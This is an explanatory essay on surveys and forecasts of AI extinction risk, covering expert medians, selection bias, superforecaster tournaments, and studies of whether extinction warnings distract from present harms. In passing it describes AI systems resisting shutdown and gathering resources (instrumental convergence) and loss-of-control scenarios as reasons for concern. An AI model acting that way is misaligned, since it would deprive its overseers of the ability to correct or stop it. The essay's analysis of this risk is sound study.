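People who survey experts about extinction usually ask for a probability rather than a level of concern. The experts' answers look more precise than the public's, but they depend just as heavily on which event they are asked about and who counts as an expert.

### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That would mean over 800 million deaths, but still be far from extinction.

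The panel answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
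| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall estimate depends on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who accepts the experts' numbers, treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities and gives rapid progress a 30% chance would estimate the risk by 2100 at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. The forecasters mostly agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could get so large, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

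In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI for another study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For 18 of those risks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual. The study counts a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe, so an expert could expect several of these and still agree with the forecasting panel that 800 million deaths by 2030 are very unlikely.

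*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2%, or who worries mainly about jobs, could also hold this view about policy.

### The survey behind the 5% figure

The figure journalists quote most often comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, although the 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025. In 2023, her team wrote to everyone they could find who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts counted 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

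The survey had three versions of its main question about extinction. About half of the researchers got the general version, and about a quarter got each of the other two.

| What AI might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
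| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers who read about losing control gave a median twice as high. Grace's team assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. As with Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

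None of the versions of the question is only about extinction. Grace included "disempowerment" to cover any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she accepts that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%. Some researchers mentioned other disasters in their written comments. The 5% figure is therefore probably too high when a headline gives it as the experts' estimate of extinction, even if every researcher answered carefully.

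### One survey, opposite headlines

Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, which is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 16.3%, and four of the ten researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

If these answers were real, a sceptical journalist could accurately report that most experts put the risk at 5% or less. A worried one could just as accurately report that experts see a one-in-six chance of the end of humanity, or that four in ten see at least a one-in-ten chance. If the researcher who said 80% had said 20% instead, the mean would drop to 10.3% and the median would stay the same.

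Researchers' answers to the general version of the question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) quotes the survey's finding that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Some reporters have confused the median with the mean. IFLScience, for example, called the 5% a mean, which made the average estimate look about a third of its actual size.

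Whether to use the mean or the median depends on what a reader thinks of the extreme answers. If she has no idea which of the ten imaginary researchers to trust, she should treat each as equally likely to be right and take the mean as her own estimate. If she suspects that people who say 80% haven't thought carefully, the median is safer.

People who ask several chatbots about the risk will get similar figures and may wrongly conclude that human experts agree. Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models the general version of the question in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Since 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, he thinks the models are probably averaging what people have written.

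### Who chose to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in Grace's survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some, for example, required researchers to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not all researchers accept.

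If many sceptics did as Dietterich did, the results would overstate researchers' concern. Grace tried to prevent this by describing the topic in her invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions on extinction. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. This is her best evidence, because they had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on the subject.

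Given the checks, it is very unlikely that campaigners produced the 5% figure, but the views of the 85% who didn't reply remain unknown. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so more replies from them would have made the results more pessimistic.

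People who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, which is also a little suspicious. Perhaps people say "5%" when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. A public survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute supports this. When they asked about human extinction in the ordinary way, the median answer was 5%. When they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

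Grace replies that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures, whereas more thought should lower the estimates of people who had simply failed to consider small numbers. Her reply is fairly persuasive for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but less so for the public. Nobody seems to have tried the lightning examples on a large group of AI researchers.

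### Superforecasters against specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters argued for months about several dangers. They made forecasts, explained their reasoning and earned rewards for persuading others.

The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI specialist gave 12%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The specialists' estimates were therefore about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. According to the Longterm Wiki, the two groups differed more on AI than on any other danger, and few people changed their minds despite the rewards.

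Months of debate did not help, as it should have if one side had simply lacked facts that the other had. This suggests that the two sides disagreed about something more basic, such as how much weight to give to humanity's survival of every earlier technology. Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before, which favours low estimates for anything unprecedented.

The specialists were also an unusual group. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement think AI is extremely dangerous. There were only about 30 AI specialists, so a few committed people could move their median. But some of them may have been drawn to the movement because they were already worried about AI, and their median of 3% is not far from the 5% in Grace's much larger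 group.

### Who counts as an expert

The median estimate varies widely with the group surveyed. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from organisations concerned with existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A month later, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who had come to Harvard for a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer was already in the 40% to 60% range before Soares, one of the book's authors, spoke.

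| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at the Harvard talk, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

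The questions differ, and the later groups had seen more capable AI, but much of the spread must come from who was surveyed. People who take existential risk seriously are more likely to research it or attend a talk about it. Kestin and Soares point out that selection can also work in the other direction. People who expect AI to kill everyone may avoid careers in building it, which would leave AI conferences with mostly less worried attendees.

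Lists of famous people's estimates have the same problem, but worse. After Coxon's resignation, millions of people discovered that AI researchers debate such numbers, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven well-known people, including Yudkowsky and LeCun. Using the midpoint of each range, I calculate a median of 20%, four times the figure from Grace's survey. Such lists include only famous people who have published a number, and someone who thinks the exercise is silly has no reason to publish one.

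The individual estimates also differ in their time frames and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk at about 50% without giving a time frame. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" within a decade has no such condition.

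Employers could influence the answers too. In Grace's survey, the median answer was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers, so working for a company didn't make people dismiss the danger. Staff at the leading AI companies may be a special case. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,171 of them signed that July, warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They know things outsiders don't, but they also work among colleagues who expect enormous change. A list of signatures, unlike a survey, also doesn't record how many people declined to sign.

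### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field tried to explain these differences with a survey published in 2025. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 completed the survey. The respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control.

Many of the experts surveyed did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the step in the extinction argument where a system gathers resources and resists being switched off. The participants who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned. Even so, 78% of all participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

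People who already worry about the danger have more reason to read about it than people who find it ridiculous, so sceptics wouldn't necessarily worry more if they understood the argument. Someone may also know an idea without knowing its name. For example, most programmers could work out that a machine can't finish a job after somebody unplugs it.

Grace's results count somewhat against the first reading. The median answer from researchers who had hardly thought about superhuman machines was the same as everyone else's, so a lack of knowledge does not always go with a lack of concern. Testing whether learning the argument changes people's minds would require teaching it to a random half of a group of sceptical researchers and comparing them with the rest. Field's survey had a 10% response rate and can't separate cause from effect, but it does show that many AI experts have limited knowledge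 of the argument that AI could end humanity.

### Where the public is more worried, and where it isn't

The Pew Research Center made the clearest comparison between experts and the public. In 2024 it put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. In the results, published in April 2025, the experts were far more optimistic, with 56% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts.

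The gap was widest on jobs and human connection. Just over half of the public, but only a quarter of experts, were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses. The public was also more worried that AI would weaken connections between people. The two groups were similarly concerned about inaccurate information, with 66% of the public and 70% of experts highly concerned, and about 55% of each group worried about biased decisions.

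The experts Pew surveyed work with AI, and most earn good money from it. They understand its benefits better than the public does, but AI is also less likely to harm them. A translator may know little about neural networks and still be right to fear for her job.

The usual pattern is reversed for large accidents, which experts consider more likely than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the median member of the public. Experts thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, which people who use AI mainly to write emails may never have considered.

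In 2022, superforecasters put the risk of extinction much lower than AI specialists did, but in 2026 they put the risk of a serious accident higher than the experts did. Someone can be very worried about AI and still think that humanity will survive it. It is therefore wrong to say simply that the public fears AI and the experts don't.

### What "most experts" think

The Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer stated, without naming a survey, that most AI experts in academia and industry see "no scientific support" for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That statement covers only imminent danger, and most experts would probably agree that extinction within a few years is very unlikely. The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance of even an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less.

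But a risk can be improbable and still have scientific support. At least half of the researchers Grace surveyed gave extinction or something similar a 5% chance or more, which suggests they didn't think the idea was baseless. Her survey set no early deadline, though, so it can't refute a claim about imminent danger.

The article also said that experts think doomsday forecasts overestimate existing technology, and there is some evidence for this. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, 76% thought that merely scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. This opinion can go out of date quickly, and it leaves open whether new methods could produce such intelligence.

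*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that there is a "broad consensus" in the field that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. One of its main pieces of evidence is that 38% of respondents in Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is a large share, but the other 62% gave a lower figure. Zeteo promised its readers nine AI experts who warned that AI could kill us all very soon. Those experts may be right, but their warnings don't show what most experts think.

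*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from Responsible AI UK, reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential threats were not their main concern. This is compatible with Grace's result, since a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about disinformation, which she considers certain. By Grace's account, the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, so self-selection is at least as much of a problem for it as for hers. According to Tech Brew, the London team complained that the "loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the wide range of views among researchers, and the surveys all support the team on that point.

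### Numbers without a track record

Critics object that all these probabilities are guesses, no matter how many people supply them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can use past impacts and known orbits to estimate the chance that a large asteroid will hit Earth, but for extinction from AI there are no past cases and no model that experts agree on. Landau-Taylor's history of failed doomsdays raises a similar doubt about long-range prediction.

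Critics also cite work by forecasting specialists. Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to this subject. Tetlock is known for identifying "superforecasters", people who predict world events unusually well, by scoring a great many forecasts that could be checked within about a year. Nobody can do this with extinction. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100, and AI specialists gave it 97%. The ratio between those probabilities is about 1.03, so if humanity does survive, nearly eighty years of waiting will have provided almost no evidence about which group judged the risk better.

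Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-range questions. According to the Longterm Wiki, participants who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The method gives forecasters a reason to think carefully about questions that can't be scored for decades, but if skilled forecasters all make the same mistake, it rewards them for predicting that mistake.

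Neither side has a good record on short-range forecasts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the tournament's specialists gave it 8.6%, but AI reached that score in time. When the institute scored the early questions in 2025, it found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about the long run.

Experts in other fields have also been too slow to expect progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a study of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median respondent thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that existing models already matched such a team. The forecasting panel's first report, by Murphy, Rosenberg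 and colleagues (2025), found that most forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or greatly helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Within a year, OpenAI made a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems.

These mistakes are a reason to take rapid progress seriously, and the panel's answers imply that rapid progress would raise the risk. But the mistakes don't show that experts have underestimated the danger of AI at any given level of ability. People who wrongly expected AI to be bad at mathematics could still be right that humans will keep control of it.

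Grace's team warned that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", Gizmodo reported. Grace argues that they are still worth asking for because every policy, including doing nothing, relies on a guess about the future. She would rather hear the guesses of thousands of informed people than rely on the unspoken guess of the official making the decision.

How precise the guess must be depends on the decision. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a programme that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 5%, the programme would save 40 million lives on average (8 billion × 5% × 10%), at $250 each. The table shows the result for this and lower risks.

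| Estimated risk of extinction | Lives saved on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 million | $250 |
| 0.38% | 3 million | $3,300 |
| 1 in a million | 800 | $12.5 million |
| 1 in 15 million | 53 | $190 million |

American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, the programme would be worth far more than it costs on either the researchers' figure or the superforecasters', so the government wouldn't need to know which group was right. The programme would barely be worthwhile if the risk were one in a million, and it would not be worth its cost at one in 15 million, the public's answer after reading about lightning.

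The calculation also assumes that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth, which is another guess. Anyone could use the same method to justify spending billions on an invented danger by giving it a probability of a few percent. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence for a probability before a government acts on it. Grace could reply that a government that ignores the danger is also assuming a probability, very close to zero, and has no better evidence for it.

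## Does extinction talk distract from present harms or change minds?

Critics think that attention, much like money, can't be given to one problem and also to another. If talk of AI extinction were only entertainment, it might distract people from the harm that AI already does. It might also excite them without teaching them anything. Researchers have tested the first prediction more thoroughly than the second.

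### The finite-attention argument

In the summer of 2023 many critics called extinction talk a distraction, but few explained how it distracted anyone. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a typical example, a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That July, three AI researchers in Montreal and a vice president of Google gave a fuller explanation in Noema magazine.

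Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems. People's attention is limited too, and they copy one another in choosing where to direct it, so public debate tends to settle on one subject. If that subject is extinction, less attention is left for jobs, privacy, biased software and authoritarian governments' use of AI.

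They also worry that fear of extinction leads to the wrong rules. Someone who wants to prevent a runaway AI may try to stop companies from publishing their models, but that could make it harder to inspect AI systems or to keep a few companies from becoming monopolies.

The Noema essay objects only to ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and doesn't call for an end to research on it. It compares the risk to that of asteroids, which have hit Earth before, but governments spend relatively little on them because another large strike is improbable. Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning, since a machine that could do without people would first need automated mines, power stations and chip factories.

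The argument therefore depends on the risk of extinction being small. Someone who puts that risk at 5% could agree that attention is limited and conclude that talk of biased software distracts from extinction. Limited attention also doesn't mean that talk of extinction must draw attention away from AI's present harms, because people who read about extinction might otherwise have read about something unrelated to AI, such as football.

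In a 2025 restatement, El Louadi adds that people may come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future catastrophe. He considers the present harms urgent and neglected, but his evidence is about how well researchers have documented each kind of risk. He doesn't measure how much attention either kind gets.

### What frightening headlines did to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

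Each participant read either five headlines with their opening lines or none. One group read only about existential threats, another only about present harms and a third only about AI's benefits. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

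The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. This is roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale.

The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would pass the usual one-in-twenty test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The last column gives the results of a stricter test that corrects for this.

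| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Passed the stricter test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Whether AI could cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Whether AI could cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
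| How much they would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but only just |
| How much they would matter | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas the distraction argument implies decreases. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people a little more suspicious of AI in general.

The one decrease deserves attention despite the paper's confident title. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, and the result narrowly missed the stricter test. The third study, which used the same question with more people, found a slight increase. The unweighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points out of ten. A large distraction effect looks very unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

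Whether or not they had seen the headlines, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to do so. This fits other polls, in which extinction also ranks low. But they rated the two about equally on how much they would matter, which is strange if they had really pictured everyone dying. They may have read the question loosely, or given a high rating to anything that sounded bad.

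Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. But a reader who is equally worried about two dangers may still have limited time to divide between them. The experiments also measured the immediate effect of five headlines on members of the public, whereas the finite-attention argument is largely about years of coverage and legislators' working hours.

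In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is simply false, which is a stronger conclusion than they support.

### Where editors, lawmakers and funders looked

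Extinction is a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects and sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

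| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential risks. Extinction got almost four times as much coverage as the environment, so critics concerned mainly with AI's energy and water use have a better case that extinction talk is a distraction. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

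These figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues checked the model's sorting of 1,060 effects against human labels and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and missing pages also kept them from reading about three-quarters of the articles they had selected. A front-page story counted the same as a short item inside. The table also combines nearly three years of coverage, so it can't show whether other harms lost space in the weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023.

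Nobody seems to have published a similar count for parliaments. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that talk of extinction would draw away money and legislators' attention, but she called the order quite comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

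The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international talks and national governments could best handle present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, however, the House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

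Foundations kept funding work on present harms after the extinction debate began. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. On 1 November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so awards made in 2023 may reflect what they thought before the debate began.

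Google searches show a similar pattern. People searched for well-known critics of AI's present harms about as often or more often after the spring of 2023 than before. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. After more than two years of extinction talk, a present harm could still draw the public's attention. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

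None of this shows what would have happened without extinction talk, because ChatGPT had made people more interested in everything about AI. Suppose the public spent 100 hours a week on AI before ChatGPT, 90 of them on present harms. Afterwards it spends 300 hours, 200 on present harms and 100 on extinction. Attention to present harms has more than doubled, although its share has fallen from 90% to 67%. We can't tell from these totals whether the 100 hours spent on extinction would otherwise have gone to present harms, or whether the people who spent them would otherwise have ignored AI.

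### Which warnings people find compelling

In a test by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction was the warning that moved people least, which makes distraction less of a danger than if it had moved them most. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

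Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most population groups. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive and put it fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their lives. The experiment didn't test these explanations. It measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed their beliefs or got them to write to a politician.

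The result doesn't fit well with the idea that extinction is the most gripping thing to say about AI, although people can be gripped by a story without being persuaded to sign a petition. Trippenbach, who works for the Seismic Foundation, and his co-authors accept that AI might cause human extinction and want laws to prevent it, but because of this result they recommend campaigning on jobs and children instead. They hope that politicians who feel pressure over those issues will regulate AI more strictly in general. If campaigners who fear extinction take this advice, they will talk more about present harms.

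Trippenbach and colleagues also give an example of entertainment that had serious effects. The 1983 television film *The Day After* made the public care more about nuclear war. They think it succeeded where AI stories fail because viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many had seen bombed cities themselves.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience answered the same questions before and after. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

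About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similar rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their estimate. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| How much people said they already knew | Number | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average change |
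|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved most because the argument was new to them and is a good one. Or any confident speaker may be able to sway people who know little about a subject. Sending a similar audience to hear a confident sceptic would help to distinguish these explanations. The fall among the experts comes from only two people.

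The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have risen after an hour on another aspect of AI. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who were asked about the same statement in a 2023 poll. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left early because the talk didn't impress them. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. The speaker was also one of the two people who wrote up the results.

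In the survey, people reported only after the talk how much they had known before it. Someone whose mind Soares had just changed might well conclude that she had known very little. That alone could produce part of the pattern in the table.

People also chose from seven ranges instead of giving an exact number. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would have moved up a range, and Kestin and Soares would have counted that as a move from 50% to 70%.

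### When the other side replies

An audience that heard both sides moved slightly in the opposite direction. At a Munk Debate in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't, and Mitchell added that such talk distracts from real problems. Beforehand, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to the sceptics, who won the debate.

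A few days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a three-point swing is a net figure and doesn't show how many people changed sides. If 20 percent had gone from yes to no and 17 percent from no to yes, the swing would still be three points, although 37 percent had changed sides. The voting system also broke down on the night, so people voted later by email, and those who did may not have been typical of the audience.

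A larger survey suggests that hearing opposing arguments does matter. AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary. When the arguments came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimates of existential risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise their estimates, but the average increase was only 1.3%. The answer format (text box, slider or buttons) affected both people's first estimates and how much they changed them, which is another reason to be careful with the ranges used at Harvard.

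Experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave each AI expert one of four texts at random and asked for their views before and after reading it. The texts were an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; Bill Joy's older essay on the dangers of technology; and an ordinary Wired article that didn't mention extinction. The experts became very slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

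Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The experts liked Russell's sober text best. One participant complained that the reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence. That figure includes anyone who would have become more worried after reading about any alarming subject for three minutes. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines change opinions, but only a little. Their experiments are better evidence because they had a control group and thousands of participants.

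### Changing an opinion and understanding an argument

These studies all measured opinions, as a probability, a vote or a level of concern. None tested whether participants could explain the argument afterwards. Groups that sponsor videos about extinction usually have even less evidence, because view counts don't show whether viewers changed their minds or learned anything.

Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were in their estimates. Confidence rose, most of all among people who had known only a little beforehand, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. But an hour with a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not they understood the argument.

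Understanding is harder to measure than opinion. Few of Field's experts knew the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation, which is much of what the term means. Agreement is no better a test of understanding than knowing the term, since someone can agree because they have seen the idea in a film.

A more useful survey would ask people, before and after a talk, why a machine that has no goal of harming anyone might still resist being switched off, and what the best objection to their answer is. Some of those who learned the most might become less worried. A woman could come to the talk with an estimate of 70% because of a film about killer robots and leave with one of 50% because she now knew which step of the argument she doubted. The Harvard survey would have recorded only the drop in her estimate.
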